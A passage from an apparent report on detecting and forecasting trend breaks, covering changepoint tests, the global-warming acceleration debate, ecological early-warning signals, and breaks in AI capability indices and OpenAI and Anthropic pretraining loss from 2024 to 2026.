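The methods so far analyze a finished series, but a factory that checks its products every hour needs to know as soon as possible when a machine goes wrong. E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, for this purpose in 1954. In the version for trends, a researcher predicts each new observation from all the earlier ones and keeps a running total of the errors. While the trend holds, positive and negative errors tend to cancel. After a change, most errors have the same sign, so the total drifts away from zero.

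Small errors add up in this test, so it can detect a change that is too small to notice in a single observation. Suppose that after a change each observation is too high by half a standard deviation of the noise. After 10 observations, the total is about 5 standard deviations, while noise alone would typically move it by 3.2. After 40 observations, it is about 20, against 6.3 for noise. The drift eventually becomes obvious, but only after many observations. Zivot adds that this test mostly detects changes in level and that other tests have more power.

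*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that assigns a probability to each possible run length, the time since the last change. With each new observation, run lengths whose data predicted it well gain probability. Each possible run then either grows by one observation or ends, which resets the run length to zero. The researcher sets the probability that a run ends, called the hazard, in advance. To forecast the next observation, the method averages the predictions from all the run lengths, weighted by their probabilities.

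Adams and MacKay tried the method on measurements from a drilled well, stock returns around the 1973 oil embargo, and a century of British coal-mining disasters. In the well data, the estimated run length fell to zero at the abrupt changes in the rock, and the forecasts became less certain just after each change because they were based on fewer data points.

The hazard can greatly affect how many observations it takes to be confident that a change has occurred. Suppose that each observation after a suspected change is ten times as probable if the change is real. With a hazard of 1 in 250, which Adams and MacKay used for the well and stock data, the probability of a change at that point is about 4 percent after one observation, 29 percent after two and 80 percent after three. With a hazard of 1 in 20, the probabilities are 34, 84 and 98 percent. The hazard also determines the forecast probability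 of a change at the next step. In these examples the researchers assumed a constant hazard, so that forecast didn't depend on any sign in the data that a change was coming.

### Has global warming accelerated?

Climate scientists have argued about breaks in a trend at least twice in recent decades. Around 2010, many people believed that global warming had paused after 1998. Later tests found that the slowdown was within the normal range of short-term variation. After the record heat of 2023, scientists argued about whether warming had sped up.

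Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, examined four records of the Earth's average surface temperature, three of which began in 1850. They fitted chains of straight lines and chose the number of breaks by BIC. In every record they found a clear acceleration in the 1960s or early 1970s and no change after that. Temperatures in 2023 were above the 99th percentile of the models' predictions, but one extreme year doesn't establish a new trend.

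Their models allowed for autocorrelation, which here means that warm years tend to follow warm years. A run of warm years is therefore weaker evidence of a new trend than the same number of independent results. When Beaulieu and colleagues left autocorrelation out, the procedure found an acceleration in 2012, which they treat as spurious because the errors clearly violated the model's assumptions.

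They also ran a test like Quandt's on the years since 1970. For HadCRUT, a British temperature record, it went like this:

1. They fitted a single line to 1970–2023, with autocorrelated noise. It rose by 0.0199 °C a year.
2. For each possible year of change, leaving out a tenth of the series at each end, they fitted two lines that met in that year. They divided the difference between the slopes by its standard error.
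3. They took the largest result, which was for 2012. The slope rose from 0.0187 to 0.0286 °C a year, a difference of 1.53 standard errors.
4. They simulated 100,000 series with the single line's slope and noise and no break, and found the largest result in each. Only 5 percent of these were above 3.11.
5. They compared 1.53 with 3.11 and concluded that they could not detect a change. It would also have failed the threshold of 2.01 for a date chosen in advance.

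The estimated increase was 53 percent, which would be a very serious acceleration if it were real. Beaulieu and colleagues therefore calculated how large an increase would have passed the test. The second slope had to be at least 0.0187 + 3.11 × 0.0065 = 0.039 °C a year, where 0.0065 is the standard error. Warming after 2012 would have had to more than double. The smallest detectable increase depends on when the change began and how long scientists wait:

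| Start of the faster warming | Detectable in 2024 | Detectable in 2030 | Detectable in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 67% | 61% | 55% |
| 2010 | 84% | 58% | 39% |

For a change in 2015, the increase had to be at least 133 percent to be detectable in 2024. This calculation showed readers how little the test ruled out. Beaulieu and colleagues wrote that it would be naive to conclude from their result that no surge had occurred.

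### Less noise, a different answer

In March 2026, Foster and Rahmstorf reported the opposite result in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, using the same changepoint test. They first ran it on the unadjusted temperature records with 2024 added, and still could not detect a change at the 95 percent level. Then they estimated how much of each record's variation came from El Niño (a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific), volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun, and subtracted it. In the adjusted data, all five records showed a change in 2013 or 2014 with over 99 percent confidence.

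The main explanation is that the adjusted data have less noise. The standard error of a slope is proportional to the noise, so halving the noise halves the smallest change that a test can detect. Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says* reports that the 2024 study did not first remove the natural influences. Beaulieu and colleagues had noted in that study that including El Niño in the model would allow earlier detection. The adjusted data also gave a higher estimate of recent warming. For the HadCRUT record it was 0.34 °C per decade, compared with 0.29 in the earlier study, although the two estimates cover slightly different years.

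The adjustment has its own errors, but the significance test assumes the adjusted data has none. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers the methods generally sound but raises this objection. Robert Lund, one of Beaulieu's co-authors, raises it too. He told Live Science, in *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*, that there was still no statistical evidence of a sudden acceleration. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather said in the same article that researchers widely agree warming has recently sped up, but that it is unclear how much of the past decade's extra warming is natural.

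The true confidence is therefore probably lower than 99 percent, but acceleration still looks likely. In an October 2024 comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert had already cited satellite and ocean measurements that showed the Earth heating faster. These measurements vary less from year to year and don't depend on Foster and Rahmstorf's adjustment.

A significant result doesn't establish the new slope either. Foster and Rahmstorf also rejected steady warming when they fitted a smooth curve instead of two lines. The curve gave a current warming rate of 0.25 to 0.29 °C per decade, depending on the record, and the two lines gave 0.34 to 0.42. They point out that the two models can't both be right, and that a significant result is only evidence against the assumption of no change.

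### How long a break can go unnoticed

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a change of a given size. Forecasters can calculate it before they see any results. Suppose that scores on a capability index have risen by 8 points a year for a long time, that individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the trend then steepens to 12 points a year. If σ is the scatter and tᵢ are the release dates of the models after the change, the standard error of the new slope is

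σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average date. For eight models spread evenly over a year, the sum is 0.857, so the standard error is 2 / 0.926, or about 2.2 points a year. For four models over half a year it is about 5.4, because there are fewer models and they are closer together in time.

The next table assumes that the forecaster knows the old slope exactly and that the models' deviations from the trend are independent. The threshold is 1.96 standard errors when the forecaster knows the date of the change and 3 when the forecaster must search for it. The threshold of 3 is close to the values of Andrews and Beaulieu. The search column counts only detections at the true date.

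| Models after the change | Standard error | Chance of detection, date known | Chance of detection, date searched for | Probability of the change after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in half a year | 5.4 | 12% | 1% | 48% |
| 8 in one year | 2.2 | 46% | 13% | 36% |
| 12 in 18 months | 1.2 | 90% | 60% | 9% |
| 16 in two years | 0.8 | Over 99% | 97% | 0.2% |

A forecaster with four new models would almost certainly fail to detect that progress had sped up by half, and one with eight would miss it more often than not. The last column starts from a 50 percent probability that the slope rose to 12 and shows the updated probability after the known-date test fails to detect a change. After half a year, that probability has barely changed. Failure to detect a break is weak evidence that there is none, unless the test had a good chance of detecting one large enough to matter.

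The forecaster can do better with stronger assumptions or better data. Assuming that the new line starts where the old one ended reduces the standard errors by about 40 to 45 percent, but the result could be wrong if the change included a sudden jump. When the date of the change is known, explaining and removing half of the noise, as Foster and Rahmstorf tried to do for temperature, raises the chance of detection after a year from 46 to 96 percent.

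Whether a test detects a change also depends partly on luck. Hansen simulated two series with equal noise and a shift in the average. The test detected a rise of 0.2 in one and dated it to within two observations, but at the 5 percent level it missed a larger shift, a fall of 0.3, in the other. It also missed a quadrupling of the variance in another simulated series.

### Warning signs before a tipping point

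Ecologists have tried to detect some breaks before they happen. A lake can stay clear for years while pollution builds up, then suddenly turn murky and stay that way. *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) proposed that many such systems show similar warning signs. As a system approaches a tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so each measurement resembles the one before it more closely and the measurements vary more widely.

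A simple model shows how the two signs are connected. Suppose that a fraction φ of any disturbance remains at the next measurement, and that random shocks with variance σ² keep arriving. The variance of the measurements is then

σ² / (1 − φ²)

When φ is 0.5, a disturbance halves in one step and the variance is 1.3σ². When φ is 0.9, halving takes between six and seven steps and the variance is 5.3σ². When φ is 0.99, halving takes 69 steps and the variance is 50σ². An ecologist who sees the variance and the similarity between successive measurements both rise could therefore suspect that φ is approaching 1, where the system would no longer recover.

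The idea has worked in at least one large experiment. Carpenter and colleagues (2011) gradually added predatory fish to a lake to change its food web, and the warning signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete. But the researchers knew a change was coming and had an undisturbed lake for comparison.

In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) tested how often the warning signs of a tipping point mislead. They simulated systems approaching a tipping point and stable systems, then compared the signs in each. With limited data, the signs in the two groups often overlapped so much that any threshold would either miss many real transitions or raise many false alarms. Comparing full models of the two cases worked better than looking for a rise in one statistic.

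In another 2012 paper, *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings criticised testing the signs on historical collapses. A stable population can collapse by chance, and simulated populations that did so often showed the supposed warning signs beforehand, even though they had not been approaching a tipping point. A researcher who studies only collapses will therefore find the signs too often and overestimate how well they work.

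False alarms are an even bigger problem when real transitions are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 lakes are close to a tipping point, and that a warning sign appears in 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the others. It will appear in 40 at-risk lakes and 190 other lakes, so only about 17 percent of the warnings will be correct.

The absence of warning signs doesn't rule out an abrupt change, because an outside shock can push a system into a new state without any slowing down beforehand. The theory also describes systems that return to equilibrium after a disturbance. A series of ever larger AI models has no such equilibrium, so there is little reason to expect these signs before a break in a scaling curve.

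### Forecasting when trends break

Economists have to keep making forecasts whether or not they can detect breaks. Hendry and Mizon (1999), in *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy*, draw on work by Michael Clements and David Hendry that assumes that the economy changes in unexpected ways and that forecasters' models are partly wrong. In this work, the main cause of repeated forecast failure is a shift in something a model treats as fixed, such as the average growth rate. After the shift, the model keeps predicting a return to the old average, so its errors are repeatedly in the same direction.

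One remedy is to forecast that the latest change will repeat. In the invented index, this means adding last year's gain to this year's score instead of adding 8. Once a full year has passed since the slope rose to 12, this method is right on average, while adding 8 gives forecasts that are 4 points too low. But last year's gain contains the noise of two measurements, so before the break the typical error is 4.9 points with this method and 2.8 with the fixed slope. After the break, it is 4.9 for both. Using last year's gain is therefore more accurate after a break only if the slope changes by more than 4 points a year.

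After a break, forecasters must also decide how much old data to keep. Hansen reports that Pesaran and Timmermann (2007) found it best to use all the observations after the break and some from before it. The older observations bias the estimate but make it less noisy. In the invented example, half a year after the break, the old slope is wrong by 4 points a year, and an estimate from the four new models is typically wrong by 5.4. Averaging the two, with a third of the weight on the new estimate, typically reduces the error to 3.2. The best weight depends on the size of the break, which the forecaster doesn't know. Hansen finds that complicated rules for choosing the data gain little over starting at the estimated break, and says there is no good theory of forecasting with breaks.

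These methods help only with breaks that have already happened. Hendry and Mizon write that no method, including the adaptable ones, is robust to unexpected breaks that come after the forecast. A changepoint test has the same limit because it compares one part of the existing record with another. Even if a test with high power shows that a trend has been steady for ten years, the trend could break next month. A forecaster who wants to rule that out needs other evidence, such as how often similar trends have broken or what could cause this one to break.

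## Trend breaks in AI loss and capability records, 2024 to 2026

Progress on several of the best-known measures of AI sped up in 2024, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026. Forecasters who extended the earlier trends would have ruled out results that came soon after. The breaks are now visible in most of these records, but researchers still disagree about what caused them and how much they depend on how ability is measured.

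### How Epoch AI builds its index

The ECI comes from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who took different papers. The theory assumes that one number describes each student's ability, and that the chance of a right answer rises with ability along an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a related index of mathematical ability. In the ECI, models take the place of students and whole benchmarks take the place of questions:

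expected score = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the benchmark's difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50 percent. The constant a, called the discrimination, sets how steeply scores rise around that point. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce the known results. The models don't all have to take the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap.

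Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a discrimination of 0.15. A model with an ability of 130 should score 18 percent, and models at 140, 150, 160 and 170 should score 50, 82, 95 and 99 percent. Ten points of ability therefore add 32 percentage points in the middle of the range but less than 4 near the top, where a few badly worded questions can hide the difference.

The results determine only the product a(θ − b). Adding 50 to every ability and difficulty would leave all the expected scores the same, and so would doubling them all and halving each discrimination. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The other scores are estimates, and some are rough. In one set of results from Epoch AI, the 90 percent interval is 121 to 130 for the original GPT-4 and 153 to 157 for GPT-5.2 Pro.

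### The break of 2024

The best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. Epoch AI found this 90 percent acceleration using models released up to December 2025, so the analysis came about 20 months after the break. It also found that METR's time horizon had grown 40 percent faster since October 2024. A horizon that had doubled every seven months would now double every five. Both accelerations began around the time developers introduced reasoning models and started to rely more on reinforcement learning.

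In a later analysis by Epoch AI, the best score among reasoning models rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first of them, compared with 6 points a year among other models. But progress among the other models was uneven. Their best score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. This faster growth began about half a year before the first reasoning model came out, so reasoning can't explain all of the acceleration. The interval around GPT-4's score is wide, so the actual rise may have been steadier. Developers may also have been using more reinforcement learning before any of their models reasoned at length.

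METR calculates time horizons by treating the time people take on each task as exact, even when it comes from a few attempts or an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. But if the people timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, the error would grow with task length and change the trend. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

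Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not require equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. For tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, length made little difference to how hard they were for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

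The best models were in the easy range in 2023 and for most of 2024. If their ability had kept improving at the same rate, the horizon should have grown more slowly once they left that range, but its growth sped up. If Fithian is right, the underlying acceleration was probably larger than 40 percent.

### Eight curves for four measures

A fit with two straight lines assumes that the rate of progress changed once, but progress could also have sped up gradually. Epoch AI compared eight possible curves in its April 2026 study. In the formulas, y is the score (or the logarithm of the time horizon), t is time in years, and the other letters are constants.

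| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One trend for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a breakpoint | At most one change, which the BIC accepts or rejects |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Slight, slowing acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The yearly gain grows by a fixed amount |
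| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | The yearly gain grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Epoch AI fitted these curves to the ECI, the time horizon, a mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML V2. The mathematics index combines the hardest level of the MATH dataset with newer and harder tests. In WeirdML, models write code for unusual machine learning problems, with five attempts at each and no outside tools.

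Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window validation, which imitates real forecasting. It fitted each curve to the earliest results (for the ECI, those up to June 2024) and measured its errors on later results. Then it added the next result, refitted the curve and measured the errors again, repeating this until it ran out of data. The main measure was the error on results in the six months after the last fitted point. Because these results were not part of the fit, the method doesn't automatically favour complicated curves.

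Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. One version included only models that set a record. Another filled in a value for every day between records, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. To test whether the top-ranked curve would stay on top with less data, Epoch AI repeated the ranking after dropping single observations or a tenth of the days at a time. It counted any curve that beat the top-ranked one in at least 5 percent of these trials as one of the best.

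Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had clearly sped up since 2023, whichever way Epoch AI prepared the data. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. But no forecaster in June 2024 would have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because no company had released such a model. Testing on later data can reveal badly chosen constants, but it doesn't remove the hindsight used to choose the curves.

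WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at what WeirdML tests, which is coding with few attempts and no tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

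Several other accelerating curves did almost as well as the reasoning split, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. An invented example shows why this matters for forecasts. All three of these curves stand at 155 today and are rising by 14 points a year:

| Years from today | Straight line | Quadratic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 141 | 143 | 144 |
| 0 | 155 | 155 | 155 |
| 0.5 | 162 | 162.5 | 163 |
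| 1 | 169 | 171 | 174 |
| 2 | 183 | 191 | 211 |
| 3 | 197 | 215 | 323 |

The curves differ by no more than 3 points over the past year, which is about the uncertainty in a single model's score. Six months ahead they differ by 1 point, so a contest based on six-month predictions can barely distinguish them. Three years ahead they differ by more than 100 points. Ruling out a score of 220 within three years requires assuming that the hyperbolic curve is wrong.

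### The faster fall in OpenAI's loss

The loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 contain a much larger break. Cotra and Denain fitted two connected lines to the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll, METR puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

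The new slope comes from only nine months of data, but a few models are enough to detect a change this large. If individual models scatter around the trend by 0.02 and OpenAI trained five of them, evenly spaced, over those nine months, the standard error of the new slope would be about 0.034 a year. The increase of 0.134 is about four times that, enough to pass even the stricter threshold that applies when the date of the break is found by searching the data.

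Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the bend is less clear than in OpenAI's. METR's researchers think this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

### Explanations for the faster fall

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In March 2026, close to the date of the break, its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have combined that research with the computing power it had built up in the meantime. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, enough time for a large training run of three to four months. gw calls this catch-up explanation the null hypothesis that other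 explanations have to beat, and criticises METR's post for leaving it out.

A rough calculation suggests that a two-year backlog would have been large enough to explain the fall in OpenAI's loss, from about 0.90 before the break to about 0.76 by November. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, that fall takes about 30 times as much effective compute. At the twelvefold annual growth that Ord derived from Epoch AI's estimates, two years of ordinary progress would multiply effective compute by 144. Kaplan's exponent came from web text and ignores the loss floor, so the 30 could be far off, but the fall doesn't seem to require any speed-up in research. Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, released 14 months earlier, which is consistent with OpenAI having stopped advancing its pretraining.

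Ord's suspicion of a measurement artefact is harder to assess. GPT-4o came with a new way of splitting text, which generally produces fewer, longer tokens that are usually harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the loss per token would have looked too high from GPT-4o onwards and progress before 2026 too slow, which probably exaggerated the break. But this can't easily explain a steep fall among the 2026 models, unless OpenAI changed the method again. If newer models train on more code, that could explain some of the fall, because both companies measure loss on code. Anthropic's milder bend is evidence against a fault confined to OpenAI's test data, but it doesn't rule out the effect of more training on code, which could appear in both companies' results.

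AI systems that help with research could also have produced the bend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, guesses that better algorithms take three to six months to affect pretraining, so a break in February would have come from the AI systems of the second half of 2025. Some of the heaviest use came later. dprkay reads an OpenAI chart as showing that token spending by a researcher at the company's 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500 a day. overfeed.news reports that Pachocki expects an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and Lorica adds that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to them. This suggests that he does not see discoveries by AI as the main reason for the 2026 fall.

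The explanations lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its loss should start to fall more slowly once the backlog is gone. If AI is speeding up the research, the loss should keep falling at least as fast. For now, gw's explanation best fits the date of the break and the difference between the two companies, though AI may have contributed to the fall later in the year.

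### Why the capability indices did not bend too

The ECI shows no break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Neither does the METR Capability Index (MCI), which METR used alongside the time horizon in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). This is surprising if lower loss makes models more capable. In Kaplan's published figures, GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss only 0.028 lower. At that rate, a fall of 0.14 would add 50 points, or more than three years of progress at the recent pace.

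METR's hypothesis about extra output tokens could explain the difference. According to Techkoll, the three researchers who proposed it think that the balance between lower loss and better use of tokens has changed over time at OpenAI. Models can use output tokens flexibly on both indices, so either kind of gain raises the score. In 2025, for example, better use of tokens might have added 12 points and lower loss 2, while in 2026 they might have added 5 and 9. The index would rise by 14 points in both years and would not show that the balance had changed.

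Researchers could easily test the hypothesis by having OpenAI's models answer questions without reasoning first. If the METR researchers are right, those scores should have accelerated in 2026 along with the fall in loss. Their being right would also mean that an index can stay steady while one of the things that drive it changes a lot. A forecaster who relied on the ECI alone in 2026 would have missed that pretraining was improving again, and could not have anticipated what would happen if better pretraining and better use of tokens sped up at the same time.

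### Separate breaks at OpenAI and Anthropic

A record of the best score from any company can hide changes at individual companies. A recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the blogger began in 2024, argues that the 2024 break in the ECI was really a break at OpenAI. The company's rate of progress roughly doubled, it overtook its rivals, and for a while its trend was the industry's trend. Anthropic did not speed up in 2024, but its rate roughly doubled in late 2025, when it was still behind, and its models have since taken the lead.

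Epoch AI's scores are consistent with this account of Anthropic. The company's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI's earlier rate is much less certain. In Epoch AI's earlier data, OpenAI's best score rose by about 2 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, but by about 10 points a year if the line starts with InstructGPT, 14 months before GPT-4. With so few models, the claim that a company's rate doubled depends heavily on where the line starts.

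When Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, its best model was about 3 points behind OpenAI's, so the company could improve quickly for months without affecting the industry record. Claude Fable 5 eventually took the lead by less than a point. Anyone forecasting the best available score should therefore also track the companies just behind the leader.

METR investigated Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and interviews with staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026)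 report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment from the companies it studies, though they give it access and tokens.

The public part of the case relies mostly on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do.

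METR guesses that about 80 percent of the acceleration is due to AI, but it calls this estimate very uncertain and says that other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If the estimate is right and the rate has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Readers can't check most of the argument, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

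nostalgebraist offers a competing explanation. Anthropic may have gone through the same change as OpenAI, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, about a year later. Few people credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, since the agents of the time were too weak. If AI assistance had been a new cause on top of reasoning, one might also expect the industry to have sped up twice, to four times its original rate, and it hasn't.

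Anthropic's scores may reflect both a one-time jump and a lasting speedup. The public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this explanation fails once METR's chart includes unreleased internal models. dprkay found that a jump combined with a steeper slope fits well, with the new slope about 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one. If so, METR's figure of 1.9 combines a one-time gain, perhaps from a larger model, with a smaller lasting change. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but dprkay is unsure whether this also applies to the jump.

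A late shift to reasoning and growing help from AI could both have contributed to the acceleration. Reinforcement learning explains some of it, but a forecaster can't conclude from this that the acceleration was a one-time event, especially when METR saw evidence that it could not publish.

### Whether the units create or hide breaks

An ECI point does not represent a fixed amount of ability, because the scale assumes that benchmark scores follow the S-shaped curve given above. A different curve could make the points above 137 twice as wide as those below without changing the models' ranking. In Epoch AI's data, the best non-reasoning models score from 126 to 138 and the best reasoning models from 137 to 162. The groups hardly overlap, so the difference between 6 and 14 points a year could come partly from the scale.

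Comparing dates avoids this problem. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and no ordinary model did better until GPT-4.5, more than five months later. That lead would be the same on any scale that ranked the models in the same order. nostalgebraist's separate breaks for OpenAI and Anthropic are also evidence that the scale isn't the whole explanation. OpenAI's progress sped up at a score of about 130, and Anthropic's at about 147. A fault in the scale at 130 should have made Anthropic's progress appear to speed up when its models passed that score in 2024, but no speed-up appeared then.

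The choice of benchmarks is a more serious problem. Suppose progress in mathematics doubles from 8 to 16 points a year while progress in another field stays at 8. An index of mathematics alone would show the full break, while an index that weights the two fields equally would show a rise from 8 to 12. The WeirdML results suggest that such differences are real. Both the ECI and the time horizon also include many software tasks, so their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated measures would be.

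Benchmarks can also hide a break. dprkay suggests that indices like the ECI may be biased towards straight lines because benchmark writers respond to the latest models and developers respond to the latest benchmarks. If each new test is just hard enough to challenge the current best models, successive generations may seem to improve by similar amounts even when the real gains are growing. ECI scores also change when Epoch AI adds results. Llama 3-70B went from 119.1 to 122.6 between two versions of the data, though the model hadn't changed. A test for a break in the latest data therefore uses better estimates of the old scores than forecasters had at the time.

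### What the old trends would have ruled out

The table below gives the date when each old trend would have reached a level that models reached sooner. The next column gives the date if progress had been 50 percent faster than the trend, a margin most people would have considered generous.

| Record and forecast date | Old trend | Later result | Date on old trend | Date with 50% margin | Actual date |
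|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, April 2024 | 8 points a year | Score of 154 | August 2027 | July 2026 | November 2025 |
| Time horizon, October 2024 | Doubling every 7 months | 28-fold increase | August 2027 | August 2026 | October 2026, if the 5-month doubling held |
| AECI at Anthropic, October 2025 | About 15 points a year | Gain of 29 points | September 2027 | January 2027 | October 2026, at METR's estimated rate |
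| OpenAI's loss, January 2026 | 0.022 a year | Loss of 0.76 | Mid-2032 | Spring 2030 | By November 2026 |

The margin was large enough only for the time horizon. Even there, a single model's score would not have been enough to tell which trend was right, because METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max spanned a factor of almost five, and after two years the horizon on the faster trend is 2.6 times that on the slower one.

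The worst forecasting miss is in the loss record, which people tend to regard as the most regular of the four. In January 2026, a forecaster might have known that a model would need a loss of 0.76 to produce major results in mathematics. Extrapolating from the trend, the forecaster would have ruled out such results for years, but they came within months. The mistake would have been to treat the trend in loss over calendar time as a law about training. If gw is right, loss fell slowly because OpenAI had stopped scaling up its pretraining, and the company could resume whenever it solved its problems.

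On WeirdML, a forecaster who extended the straight-line trend would have made better predictions than one who expected reasoning models to speed up progress on every benchmark, at least through Epoch AI's study in April 2026.

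## Which negative forecasts the evidence can support

Extending the old trend would have worked well for WeirdML and very badly for OpenAI's loss. Forecasters need some way to tell beforehand which negative forecasts to trust, and a good guide is how far the claim goes beyond what people have measured. This table ranks four kinds of forecast, starting with the best supported:

| Forecast | What has to be true | Real example |
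|---|---|---|
| A model with a given recipe and compute will not get below a stated loss | The loss curve continues without a break | Marin's forecast for its largest Delphi model |
| The next model will not exceed a stated score on a familiar test | The score stays on its own curve, and post-training brings no surprises | Meta's forecast for Llama 3 on school science questions |
| An ability will stay absent until training has grown by a stated factor | All four premises hold, and the tests would have found the ability | Anthropic's sixfold safety margin |
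| No AI system will do something before a stated date | All four premises hold for every developer, and the forecaster knows how fast compute, data and methods will improve | AI researchers' 2024 estimate for solving a famous mathematical problem |

### Forecasts of a loss or a score

Marin's forecast was within 0.2 percent of the final loss. After several forecasts that accurate, a forecaster could safely say that the loss of the next model in the series won't be more than 1 percent below the prediction. This depends on the loss curve continuing and the recipe staying the same. Because the claim doesn't depend on how loss relates to ability, it doesn't rule out any ability.

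A forecast of this kind can fail if someone extends it from one training recipe to a whole technology. In the 2020 scaling laws, efficient training needed little extra data as compute grew. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that once data became the limit, ten times the compute would lower the loss by only about 7 percent instead of 11. They conjectured that Transformer language models would reach their maximum performance where the compute and data laws crossed, at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days. GPT-4 used more than 20 times that compute, and the loss of OpenAI's models has kept falling since. The slow growth in data came from the 2020 recipe, and developers soon switched to using much more text.

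A score forecast is reasonably safe when the same curve has already predicted the scores of models left out of the fit. Meta's forecast for Llama 3 was slightly too low, so anyone who had ruled out a higher score would have been wrong. An upper limit on a model's score therefore has to exceed the prediction by a margin based on past errors. If similar forecasts have typically missed by 3 points, a limit 6 points above the prediction should hold about 97 or 98 percent of the time, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve and the new model is no more unusual than the earlier ones.

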